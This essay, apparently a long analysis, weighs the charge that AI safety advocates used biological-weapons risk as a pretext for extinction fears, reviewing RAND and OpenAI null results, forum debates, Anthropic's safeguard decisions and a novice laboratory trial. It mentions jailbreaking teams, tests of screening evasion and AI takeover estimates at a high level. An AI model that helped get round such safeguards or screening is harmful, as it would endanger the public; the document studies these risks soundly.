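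Some of the bill's supporters did worry about extinction, and they were open about it. Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047*, an account from the supporters' side, says that Elon Musk had always been interested in AI safety. It also says that SAG-AFTRA, the union for film and television performers, supported the bill. The union's letter to the governor was apparently about AI copying its members' voices and taking their jobs, while a later open letter showed more interest in existential risk. Wiener could truthfully describe the bill's focus even if some of its supporters cared more about something else.

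Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) attributes the veto to pressure from "an eclectic mix of critics", including members of Congress. In the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), Lofgren welcomed the veto and said that rules about AI risk should rest on "empirical data".

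### Who made the full accusation

*Propaganda or Science* comes closest to the full pretext charge, but 1a3orn wrote it before either null result and did not allege a hidden fear of extinction. In the forum discussion *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism*, one commenter thought the essay implied that Open Philanthropy was either bad at oversight or "intentionally producing disingenuous propaganda", but wasn't sure whether to agree. Another commenter, Smith, pointed out that the foundation had also funded research arguing that AI was not an important contributor to biorisk. One such paper doesn't clear the foundation, but it counts against the claim that the foundation got the conclusions it paid for.

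Other writers alleged hidden agendas without using the uplift studies. In April 2024, The Federalist's *Biden's AI Executive Order Embraces Radical Ideology Over Innovation* described an "infiltration" of government by effective altruists and predicted political censorship of AI. The article doesn't mention biological weapons. The newsletter From the New World called SB 1047 "a microcosm of Doomer influence". It accused one of the bill's sponsors, the Center for AI Safety, of being dishonest about the bill's text by falsely advertising that an amendment had eliminated a proposed regulator.

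Ng did make a claim about pretexts after the veto. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, he wrote that some people use "science fiction narratives of dangerous AI superintelligence" to advance their agendas. This reverses the pretext charge by making the fear of extinction the cover story. In a statement to the Senate, Ng suggested that the real motive might be large companies' wish to avoid competing with open-source software. He also acknowledged that some people who promote fears about AI are sincere.

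| Source | Accusation | Does it use the 2024 results? |
|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* | Mistaken and exaggerated | Yes |
| ITIF | Mistaken and exaggerated | Yes |
| Princeton Engineering | Exaggerated | Yes, RAND's |
| Lentzos and colleagues | Exaggerated | Not by name |
| Lofgren's letter | Too little evidence | Indirectly |
| *Propaganda or Science* | Skewed research | No, it came earlier |
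| LeCun, in The Decoder | Helps companies avoid competition | No |
| Ng, to the Senate | Helps companies avoid competition | No |
| The Federalist | Hidden political agenda | No |

Writers who used the null results accused advocates of error or exaggeration, while those who alleged bad motives cited funding, appointments or commercial interests as evidence.

### The inference, step by step

To get from the null results to a pretext, someone would have to argue roughly as follows:

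1. The models gave people no measurable help with biological weapons.
2. Advocates knew this, or should have known it.
3. They went on warning about biology anyway.
4. So something else moved them, namely the fear of extinction.

"No measurable help" is a fair summary of RAND's result, but it is debatable as a summary of OpenAI's. The argument also depends on the claim that the danger was not real, and many of the advocates' warnings were about later models, which neither study tested.

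Advocates who should have known better were careless, but they were deceiving people only if they did know. Amodei and Alstott testified months before either study came out, so they can't have been ignoring the results. They could have known that nobody had published a controlled test, which is a reason to accuse them of overconfidence. Even after January 2024, someone could read both studies carefully and still believe in the danger, because neither was large enough to rule out a moderate effect.

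Whether advocates disregarded the null results depends on what each of them said. Those who stopped calling current models dangerous but still worried about future ones were responding reasonably to the evidence, while those who kept calling current models dangerous, as if nobody had tested the claim, were not. Wiener's case is mixed. He wrote that models were approaching a dangerous level, which is consistent with the null results, but he did not mention those results.

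Finally, even an advocate who ignored the studies might have had no hidden aim. People hold on to beliefs because they are stubborn, have staked their reputation on them, or prefer to be cautious. A critic would have to rule out these explanations and then show that the hidden aim was to prevent extinction, rather than to gain the commercial advantage that Ng suspected or bring about the censorship that The Federalist feared, and scores on a planning task can't do either.

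### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much a null result should change someone's mind about a claim. The new odds that the claim is true are the old odds multiplied by the chance of seeing the result if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Whether GPT-4 helps a student plan an attack depends on GPT-4 and the student, not on why an advocate in Washington is worried. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain advocate used biology as a pretext. If a null result is 80 percent likely whether or not the advocate is sincere, the reader should still think the chance of a pretext is 30 percent after seeing one.

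One objection is that sincere people usually have some reason for what they say, whereas a pretender would say it whether or not it was true. A sincere warning is therefore more likely to be correct. To be generous to this objection, suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the models give a medium-sized boost if the advocate is sincere, but only a 20 percent chance if they are pretending. Otherwise the models give no boost. A study with 25 people in each group detects a medium-sized effect about 40 percent of the time and reports an effect that isn't there 5 percent of the time. The chance of a null result is then:

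- if the advocate is sincere, 1 − (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.74
- if the advocate is pretending, 1 − (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.88

The new odds are 3/7 × 0.88/0.74, or about 0.51, so the chance of a pretext rises from 30 percent to 34 percent. A better study would raise it further, but even a perfectly accurate one would leave it slightly below half.

| Evidence | Chance if sincere | Chance if pretending | New chance of a pretext |
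|---|---|---|---|
| Null result, unrelated to motive | 80% | 80% | 30% |
| Null result, small study | 74% | 88% | 34% |
| Null result, perfect study | 40% | 80% | 46% |
| Positive result, perfect study | 60% | 20% | 13% |
| Private message admitting a pretext | 0.1% | 5% | 96% |
| No such message found | 99.9% | 95% | 29% |

A positive result would not refute the pretext charge either. On these generous assumptions, it would lower the chance of a pretext to about 13 percent, and if the result is unrelated to motive, that chance would not change at all. A warning given for dishonest reasons can still be correct. Results from later models could likewise show that a forecast was correct without showing that the forecaster believed it.

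### Evidence that could separate sincerity from pretext

A private message in which someone admits they don't believe in the biological danger would be strong evidence of pretext, because sincere people would almost never write one. It would have to be fairly explicit, since someone who fears both biological attacks and extinction could also write that "biology is what senators will listen to." Failing to find such a message is only slight evidence of sincerity, because most pretenders wouldn't write one or would keep it hidden.

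Advocates' reactions to unwelcome results are also evidence of their motives, though weaker. Both sincere advocates and pretenders might point out that the studies were small, since this is true and suits both. An advocate who pays for a better study that could embarrass them, or publicly withdraws a claim, is more likely to be sincere, because a pretender gains little from doing either.

The rules that advocates ask for can also be checked for signs of a pretext. In *AI Biorisk*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional a week after RAND's report, Dean Ball argued that AI models are the wrong thing to regulate if the aim is to stop biological attacks, because software spreads too easily and terrorists won't comply with federal standards. He preferred controls on physical steps, such as mandatory screening of DNA orders, export rules for machines that make DNA, and identity checks on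 customers of automated laboratories. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) later recommended studying the whole chain from materials to release, and concentrating on models made for biology rather than on all general-purpose ones. Support for measures like these counts against a pretext, as does the support of Soice and colleagues and Alstott for DNA screening.

Biden's executive order does fairly well on this test. It included provisions on DNA screening and required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. Ball noted that this threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A drafter who cared only about AI escaping control would have had little reason to lower it for those models.

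SB 1047 fits a biological threat less well. Testing large models for the ability to help make weapons is a reasonable response to Amodei's warning. But the $100 million threshold would have missed small specialised models, such as one Ball mentioned that designs genetic sequences and would cost about $1,000 to train on rented computers. The bill also required developers to be able to shut down models in their possession. This requirement makes more sense for an AI that is out of control than for a would-be attacker, whose account a company can close.

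Wiener had ordinary explanations for some of this. He set the threshold high to spare small companies, and he said California usually addresses related problems in separate bills, so the lack of a rule on DNA orders means little. The shutdown requirement also fits his description of the bill as aimed at several kinds of catastrophe, including cyberattacks. ITIF thought that early proposals for regulating AI would have done nothing about the main biosecurity problems. Even if that is true of SB 1047, it doesn't show that Wiener was insincere, since sincere legislators also write ineffective laws.

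## What safety advocates said and did after the null results

RAND's final report soon reached LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two discussion sites where many AI safety advocates debate. Some readers there feared extinction from AI and had also repeated the warnings about biology. If those warnings had been only a pretext, these readers would have had little reason to publicise a result that weakened them.

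### How the forums took RAND's result

The person who posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum had shared earlier claims about AI and bioterrorism, both privately and in the movement's monthly newsletter. They posted the report partly because they thought the negative result deserved attention too. Their summary was accurate and stated that none of the teams had produced a viable plan.

On LessWrong, the link first appeared under a title claiming that RAND didn't believe current language models helped with developing biological weapons. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the site, reworded it because he thought an organisation that large couldn't have such a specific belief. Another reader wanted the title to mention only attack planning, since that was all RAND had tested. That reader still called the study considerable evidence that current models gave at most trivial help with any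 part of making a weapon, but a study of written plans can't support a claim that broad. Someone else praised the study's design, wasn't very surprised by the result, and hoped AI companies would have RAND repeat the test on new models before releasing them.

Readers on both sites objected that RAND had tested models with their safeguards on, so its result applied much less to open-weight models. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter replied that RAND had included an extra team skilled at getting around safeguards. RAND attributed that team's high score to its reading of published papers. The original poster conceded that the summary should have mentioned the team. This only partly answers the objection, because no team in the study had a model with its safeguards removed. Another reader wanted to see a test of such a model and had no strong expectation about the result.

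Sincere people and pretenders could both have raised the objection about safeguards, so the concessions are better evidence of sincerity. One LessWrong reader also argued that people worried about extinction should want a confident answer about biology, because open models had been vital to research on keeping AI under control and restricting them over an imaginary danger would be a serious mistake.

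However, most of these people were ordinary forum users, so their reactions are evidence about the movement's members but only weak evidence about Alstott or anyone else who testified to Congress.

### The defence that the warnings were about future models

Advocates' main defence was that they had been worried about future models all along. One commenter complained that critics had mistaken the warnings for claims about current chatbots, and went further, writing that nobody serious was saying current systems created a significant biological risk. Statements from 2023 show this was mostly true, with one important exception.

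| Source | On the models of 2023 | On later models |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Their help was incomplete and unreliable | They might fill in every difficult step by 2025 or 2026 |
| Anthropic | The effect was probably small | They would pose a serious risk in two to three years |
| Seger and colleagues | They were not too risky to release | It was prudent to assume that the next generation could be |
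| Soice and colleagues | They could not reliably guide a non-expert | They would make pandemic agents widely accessible |
| Alstott | They could already help small groups cause pandemics | They would eventually let one person kill millions |

Alstott is the exception, though some people in the field made similar claims less formally. One of the hackathon paper's authors said online that the release of Llama 2 had harmed everyone on Earth. When a reader said this was not credible, the author admitted overreacting but compared the release to handing out dirty bomb kits outside a subway station. Someone who built biological tests for AI models later wrote that Llama 2 and Mixtral, an open model from December 2023, were potentially already quite dangerous if trained further in the right way.

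These remarks weaken the defence because they are plainly about existing models. But they also make a pretext less likely, because both people sound frightened of biorisk and were writing on a forum where nobody needed a cover story to talk about extinction.

The hackathon paper also did not clearly distinguish present models from future ones, as one of its authors admitted. In *Public Weights?*, their colleague traced the confusion to two competing messages: that anyone can remove a published model's safeguards, and that current models without safeguards already help people cause a pandemic. The paper is now titled *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?*, but a forum thread about it has the same title without the word "future". The authors apparently added the word later. If so, they did so by 1 November 2023, when their colleague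 quoted the longer title, so they can't have been reacting to RAND's null result.

Amodei's forecast also came months before the null results, so advocates didn't invent the defence afterwards. It could still become an excuse if they postponed the danger every time a study found nothing. People who warned only about "future models" made a claim that no study of existing models could refute. Amodei's forecast had a date, which makes it much harder to postpone. The LessWrong reader who praised RAND's study also gave a date, expecting that models due later in 2024 might change the results dramatically.

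Advocates also disagreed about which future models would be too dangerous to publish. One commenter thought the AI safety community largely agreed that releasing some future systems might raise biological risk unacceptably, but not on which ones, and said this vagueness was a large part of what worried supporters of open models. Another replied that if nobody knows which systems will be safe, researchers should find out before a developer publishes something it can't take back. This is a good argument for more testing, but developers also need to know what result would permit a release.

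A supporter of open models proposed a more demanding test. They expected AI to become useful for making weapons because it was becoming useful for almost everything, and noted that electric lighting and paper are useful in a weapons laboratory too. They would change their mind if AI helped with biological weapons more than it helped with other work. Someone replied that the test should compare how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. This is the better test, because a model could speed up vaccine research more than weapons research and still make the world more dangerous if one attack spread faster than anyone could distribute a vaccine.

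### Requests for better evidence

RAND and OpenAI could both be suspected of wanting to find a danger, but both published null results. Some individual advocates had also asked for proper experiments before those results came out. *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, agreed with 1a3orn that policy papers were making overconfident claims, and called for bodies such as the British and American AI Safety Institutes to run better-designed experiments on whether frontier models increase the risk.

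The replies were more mixed. One person thought the hackathon study, even with its flaws, justified temporary regulation while researchers ran more rigorous tests. Another guessed that AI might add about 20 percent to a risk of bioterrorism that was already unacceptable. A third suspected that fear of AI-assisted attacks had influenced British and American policy. This person thought strong statements might have been fair "to make potential risks salient" when there had been no time for studies, and added that advocates should now revisit their assumptions.

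That last reply comes close to defending exaggeration. The writer believed the risk might be real and wanted evidence for it, so they weren't describing a pretext. But they were willing to accept a public claim stronger than the evidence supported. Critics who accused advocates of overstating the danger could fairly cite the reply.

Other people who wanted regulation were more critical. One LessWrong commenter would "really like AI to be regulated more" but thought the hackathon paper looked more like advocacy than research, because anyone curious about the answer would have compared the model with a search engine. The commenter predicted that access to Google would help more than the models. Someone who only wanted a useful argument for regulation would have had no reason to criticize the paper.

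*Public Weights?* also called for a follow-up study with a group that had no language model. It included a guess that this group would do quite a bit worse, and gave a prediction market's 17 percent odds of that outcome alongside it, which made the guess easy for others to check. RAND's study wasn't the proposed test, since its models still had their safeguards, but its result was closer to the market's view than to the guess.

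He also described how he had come to worry about AI. In 2017 he had asked people for examples of how AI might be dangerous, and hadn't found any of them very convincing. By 2023, a chatbot that walks someone through creating a pandemic seemed plausible to him. In his case biorisk wasn't a pretext for some other fear of AI, since the other examples had never persuaded him. He also regretted the argument's conclusion, because he thought a world without open models would be a massive loss of potential.

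### Ryan Greenblatt's case against opposing release

In 2025 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a forum post about whether people should oppose open-weight models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons. He put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30 percent, and thought that releasing such models would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if companies kept the weights private with good safeguards.

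Greenblatt started from COVID's death toll of about 30 million and an estimate that open models at this level would raise the yearly chance of a similar pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. That figure is an average over possible outcomes, since in most years nobody would die, but in a few there might be a catastrophe. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.3 points, or some pandemics much deadlier than COVID. He acknowledged that the estimate was very uncertain and depended heavily on how many moderately competent bioterrorists there are. One reader called 0.1 percent too low, while another asked why terrorists don't already use easier ways to kill large numbers of people.

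If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, 100,000 deaths a year cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion. Greenblatt doubted that the ordinary benefits of publishing the weights were that large. He still thought release was probably better overall, because it would help outside researchers study how to control AI and make the public more aware of what AI can do. Both effects could reduce the risk of a takeover.

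His conclusion depends on how he weighs the two dangers. He estimated that AI takeover and other causes might kill 20 percent of humanity in expectation, or about 1.6 billion people. To save 100,000 of them, open models would have to reduce that risk by only about one part in 16,000. Someone who thinks a takeover is very unlikely would need a far larger reduction, and would probably reach the opposite conclusion. The benefit to safety research is also doubtful. One commenter looked for research using the weights of DeepSeek's largest open models and found little, and Greenblatt agreed that further open releases might make hardly any difference.

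He didn't recommend campaigning for release, which he described as paying "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. But he thought that people mainly worried about losing control of AI shouldn't campaign against it either, at this level of capability, because from their point of view release was probably beneficial and a fight with supporters of open models would hurt them politically. He also thought they shouldn't argue that release would do more harm than good if they didn't believe it. He still wanted them to criticise companies that broke their own safety policies or misled people about the danger. His view would change for more powerful models, such as those that could greatly speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help.

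Greenblatt's advice was nearly the reverse of what we would expect if biorisk were a pretext. He believed a biological argument against open models was true, but advised people who shared his fear of an AI takeover not to use it. He is only one researcher, and he wrote more than a year after the null results, so his post can't show what anyone intended in 2023. It does show that people can fear extinction without wanting to ban open models, which weakens any argument that infers one from the other.

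### Advocates who emphasised the easier argument

Some advocates said that they or their colleagues had de-emphasised their main fear. Akash, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, described 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023, when he worked at the Center for AI Safety. He usually told them he was concerned about global security risks from advanced AI and listed several dangers, including loss of control, which he rarely emphasised. "I didn't hide it," he wrote, but he would probably stress it more if he could do the meetings again.

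When a reader asked to see the list, Akash recalled in the comments on *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* that he had based it on an overview of catastrophic risks by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. He liked that the overview included dangers that felt "less speculative", such as malicious use, as well as ones that people had called more speculative, such as AI that acts against human wishes. This is a mild admission of strategic framing. But he never mentioned biology specifically, and after his employer published its one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, he brought it up in his meetings, which someone trying to hide a fear of extinction would not have done.

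Akash also complained about the culture among AI safety advocates in Washington. He was surprised by how strongly it discouraged him and his peers from telling people what they actually thought instead of what would be well received. He accepted that some advocates might lose influence if they were completely direct.

*AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative, especially without a focus on explaining the risk of extinction* was harsher. It accused other advocates of not saying that the rules they proposed were meant to prevent extinction, and called this dishonest. It also said this could backfire, because officials who didn't know the real aim might be satisfied with AI that behaves well only until it is smart enough to kill people. The passage names no one and doesn't mention biology.

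The most direct testimony comes from Nate Soares (2025), in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* and his replies to readers. Soares heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about extinction from AI. He wrote that advocates are often motivated by the danger of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, but decide to talk about something else, such as AI-enabled biorisk, "perhaps because they think it is more palatable". He worried about people who meet officials and discuss only biology, never mentioning loss of control, and thought this happened "pretty often".

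His best anecdote is about nuclear material rather than biology. At a dinner with an elected official in late 2024, he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, and the boldest guest suggested that future AI might help Iranians figure out how to build nuclear material. The official replied that they were much more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

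Soares was also friends with some of the people who helped draft SB 1047. He had advised them to be much more explicit that AI threatened human extinction, and thought they would have written a very different bill if they had believed that everyone already understood the danger. One of them took the veto as evidence that his advice was wrong, since the bill had been slightly too controversial even without it. Soares argued that politicians such as Ted Cruz and J.D. Vance saw attempts to regulate AI as a burden on an ordinary industry or a favor to its biggest companies, because nobody had told them plainly what the regulation was for. If people really expected AI to kill everyone, he wrote, a bill calling for annual reports would look "fishy". This plausibly explains how people can come to suspect a pretext even when every stated reason is true.

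Soares had first-hand experience of such meetings, but he could only infer what his colleagues were thinking. He was also promoting a book that argues for bluntness. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, doubted one of his explanations, that advocates sounded unsure in front of officials because they had spent so long debating whether the chance of disaster was 25 or 90 percent. In the same discussion, a commenter thought the SB 1047 drafters they knew were willing to say it was ridiculous that AI companies faced no constraints against extreme risks. Soares replied that saying this in private was different from writing it into a bill.

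He also considered the objection that many people in Washington really do care about biorisk. He bet that they would stop putting biology first if the whole world accepted that the race to superintelligence was suicidal. But even if he was right, that would show only that biology was their second priority, not that they would lose interest in it if they stopped fearing extinction.

There is little direct evidence for the pretext charge. Akash played down one of his fears but did not hide it, and Soares accused unnamed colleagues of hiding theirs. Neither described anyone who thought the biological danger wasn't real, or any instruction to raise biology first because officials would find it easier to accept.

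Advocates may not have needed to hide a fear of extinction. Akash expected congressional staff to dismiss it as science fiction and was surprised by how open-minded they were. *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI x-risk* was meant to be a set of relevant excerpts, but the senators and witnesses discussed the subject so much that the result was closer to a transcript. Later advocates showed officials evidence about loss of control directly. *Best practices already exist... the priority bottleneck is not finding more best practices*, a 2026 post, describes one group's presentations to policymakers, most of which used a research paper on misaligned AI agents.

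### What the requested rules would do

During the debate over *Propaganda or Science*, one critic said the discussion looked as if the goal was to ban open models and biorisk was the means. The critic exempted the person they were replying to and blamed the think tanks and prominent people who kept mentioning biology. This version of the charge is easier to check, because if it is true, these advocates should have asked mostly for limits on AI models and shown little interest in other ways of preventing a biological attack.

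| Measure | Effect on a would-be biological attacker | Effect on an AI that escapes control |
|---|---|---|
| Screening DNA orders | Makes it harder to get materials, with or without AI | Doesn't prevent the escape, but might deny the AI a weapon |
| Cleaner indoor air, wastewater monitoring, faster vaccines | Limits the damage | Doesn't prevent the escape |
| Removing virology from training data | Makes the model less helpful | Little |
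| Safety tests before release | Useful if they cover biology | Useful if they cover loss of control |
| Reporting rules based on computing power | Some, but can miss small biological models | Directly relevant |
| Licences for advanced AI developers | Some | Directly relevant |

Someone with either fear might ask for licensing and computing thresholds, so asking for them doesn't show which fear an advocate had in mind. Akash was working on a licensing proposal when he met the congressional staff, and he talked to them openly about extinction. Alstott's mix of measures on computing and synthetic DNA is what one would expect from someone with both fears.

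Measures that address only biological threats are more informative, and people close to the AI safety movement called for many of them. Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, wrote a guide to preventing AI-assisted pandemics, and thanked Hendrycks, Casagrande and two of the hackathon paper's authors, among others, for their contributions and feedback. Newman wanted chatbot developers to leave certain biological knowledge out of their models and test them before release, but he also recommended better ventilation, germicidal ultraviolet light, wastewater monitoring at airports, stockpiles of protective equipment and faster vaccine production. These other measures would also help against natural epidemics, and none of them restricts AI. The people he thanked didn't necessarily endorse his list, but Hendrycks's organisation sponsored SB 1047, so at least one prominent supporter of rules for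 AI models had taken part in work on biological defences.

Someone using biorisk as a pretext for restricting AI models would have a reason not to recommend DNA screening, even though doing so takes almost no effort and could make them look sincere. The better screening works, the weaker the biological argument for restricting models becomes. Greenblatt thought that much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models that help amateurs, but not from later models that could help experts develop new weapons.

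## Benchmarks, company risk decisions and laboratory trials since 2025

Amodei's forecast to the Senate was about the models of 2025 and 2026. Those models beat most experts on a quiz about laboratory problems and help people write much better attack plans. But in the one large laboratory trial so far, novices using mid-2025 models were no more likely to complete the work than novices using only the internet.

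### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio introduced the Virology Capabilities Test in the spring of 2025. This benchmark, a fixed set of questions for comparing models, covers problems that arise in virology experiments, and the questions often include a photograph. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed it for the research institute Epoch AI along with other tests that AI companies use. The questions were meant to be impossible to answer with a web search. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's model o3 outscored 94 percent of them.

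The marking partly explains why the experts scored so low. In the version that Anthropic uses, a model has to pick every true statement in a list and no false ones. On a hypothetical list of six statements, an expert who judges each one correctly 80 percent of the time would get all six right about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). Someone who is right 90 percent of the time would get all six right 53 percent of the time. An expert who scores 22 percent may therefore know a great deal, and a fairly small advantage on each statement is enough to double the score.

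Specialists with a search engine did worse than o3, which still answers part of 1a3orn's objection that the internet could substitute for a model. The result doesn't meet the blocker principle, because the test can't show whether a lack of troubleshooting advice stops people from making weapons.

Jasper Götting, a SecureBio researcher, told Transformer that the result shocked his team at first because they had written the questions to test hands-on knowledge. He came to think that people call such knowledge "tacit" because they can't hold all the scattered pieces of information in their heads without years of experience, while a model can. This is a plausible explanation of how models diagnose problems, but laboratory work also takes physical skill. A model may correctly explain why a dish of cells is dying, but a novice may still contaminate the next one.

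Ho and Berg thought sceptics somewhat overstated the importance of this physical kind of tacit knowledge, because virologists don't seem to rank it far above other obstacles. They also pointed out that a quiz leaves out access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to arrange without anyone noticing. A novice would also have to notice the problem, describe it in the right terms and attach the relevant picture alone, whereas in a quiz question all of this has already been done.

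They concluded that a low score on such a benchmark is reassuring, while a high score is ambiguous. The benchmarks also no longer help much in telling new models apart. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had already passed the expert average on the virology test by early 2025, so Anthropic regarded the test as saturated. According to *RSP Evaluations*, a set of outside notes on one of the company's system cards (the reports that accompany new models), Claude Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 percent and Mythos Preview 57.4 percent in 2026. Both scores are far above the expert average, but neither measures how much a person could do with the model. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* accepts that uplift studies would be the strongest evidence, but argues that benchmarks have an important place below them.

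### Anthropic's precaution with Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of stricter protections against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. They include classifier programs that monitor conversations and block a narrow range of dangerous help. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started preparing them even though its previous model didn't need them, because it expected a later model soon would.

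The decision was explicitly precautionary. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could help someone with a basic technical education make a weapon. It said it could no longer rule this out. The test results were mixed, as the model's system card shows:

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Result for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Up to 2.8 times the control score is acceptable; 5 times is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
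| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules out concern; above 80% confirms it | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 72% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | The expert average, 22.1% | Above it |
| Questions about biological weapons | Better than experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing DNA orders that get past screening | A workable design that also evades several screening methods | Never managed both |

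The planning trial is the closest to the studies by RAND and OpenAI. Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans, and people with only the internet averaged 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for people with Claude Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people with Opus 4. But every participant made at least one critical mistake, so even a much higher score didn't mean the plan would work.

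Opus 4's measured ratio was below the 2.8 line, but the small groups gave Anthropic good reason to act anyway. Anthropic reported the groups' scores as 25 ± 13 percent and 63 ± 13 percent. If those margins are standard deviations and each group had nine people, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, a range that includes 2.8. If the margins are standard errors, the range is even wider. Anthropic therefore could not honestly have said that the model was below the line.

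Anthropic's thresholds themselves are harder to defend. Ho and Berg noted that the company didn't explain where they came from or publish the marking scheme. They also found the higher threshold puzzling, since five times the control group's 25 percent score is 125 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that written plans are a much weaker guide to danger than a real attempt, and said it kept similar thresholds to be conservative.

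Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) presented the trial in a footnote as an important update to RAND's null result, and attributed the change to better models. Better models are probably part of the explanation, but the studies differed in other ways too. RAND's models still had their safeguards on. RAND also gave its teams seven weeks, while Anthropic's participants had two days, and a tool that saves time will look more valuable when time is short. The comparison within Anthropic's own trials is more convincing. Claude Sonnet 3.7, the previous model, gave an uplift of 1.53 times under Deloitte's updated marking scheme, compared with 2.53 times for Opus 4. That is a large rise for models released only a few months apart, though the groups were very small.

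### Later ratings, and what outsiders can check

OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it rated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology. The company said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. In December, according to Transformer, OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to give such help. It is hard to say what result would contradict that description, so a company can keep using it for a long time.

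Anthropic has since made stronger claims about its models' capabilities than it did about Opus 4. In February 2026 it released Claude Opus 4.6 with the same level of protection as Opus 4. This time the decision was "based on the model's demonstrated capabilities", whereas Anthropic had protected Opus 4 because it couldn't rule such capabilities out. It said it was still unsure how uplift in tests translates into real-world uplift. Later that year Anthropic reported in the system cards for Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 that both models had passed its threshold for help with known biological weapons, but not the higher one for novel weapons.

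The public evidence for the stronger claims is still thin in the same places. *RSP Evaluations* gives some figures from the card for Mythos Preview, which preceded Mythos 5. In a virology planning trial, average scores ranged from 0.27 for the control group to 0.68 for people using Mythos Preview as an agent. Those using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those using Opus 4.6. The plans were getting better but still contained several serious mistakes on average. Readers can see scores like these but can't read or re-mark the plans.

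Information hazards justify some of the secrecy, but Ho and Berg doubted that they fully explained it, because companies also leave out harmless details such as the range of possible scores. Ho and Berg counted ten published biological evaluations for Anthropic's Opus 4, four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and none from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. *Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven companies by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, lists a trial only for Anthropic. It evidently left out older work, such as OpenAI's test of GPT-4.

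Ho and Berg also worried that companies have an incentive to test too little or report too little, whereas other critics think companies exaggerate. A finding of danger obliges a company to add safeguards that annoy customers and slow down releases. Ho and Berg concluded that the published tests were not strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified. Both judgements seem right, because a company needs much less evidence to add a filter to its own product than a government needs to restrict everyone's products.

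### 153 novices in a laboratory

The best evidence about hands-on work comes from Active Site, a non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates, half of them studied a biological science, and about a fifth came from the humanities or other non-scientific fields. Earlier laboratory trials were very small. Anthropic's 2024 pilot had eight participants and found no sign of uplift, although all of them did surprisingly well at its fairly basic tasks.

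The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had four hours of training in using the models. The participants then worked alone in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, without safety classifiers.

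The five tasks together resemble the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The staff gave them goals and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but no instructions. The assessors didn't know which group had produced each sample.

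Before the trial began, the researchers committed to one main outcome, the number of participants who would complete the core sequence of cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Marcus had asked for a single preregistered test of this kind after OpenAI's study, although he wanted it to test experts.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
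| Completed cell culture | 53 of 77 (68.8%) | 42 of 76 (55.3%) |
| Completed cell culture, among people with near-full attendance | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) |

Nine of the 153 participants finished the core sequence, five in the internet-only group and four in the model group. That difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76). The p-value for the cell culture result was just above the usual threshold (p = 0.059). The result was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions (p = 0.025), but that comparison is less trustworthy because they were not a random sample of those who started.

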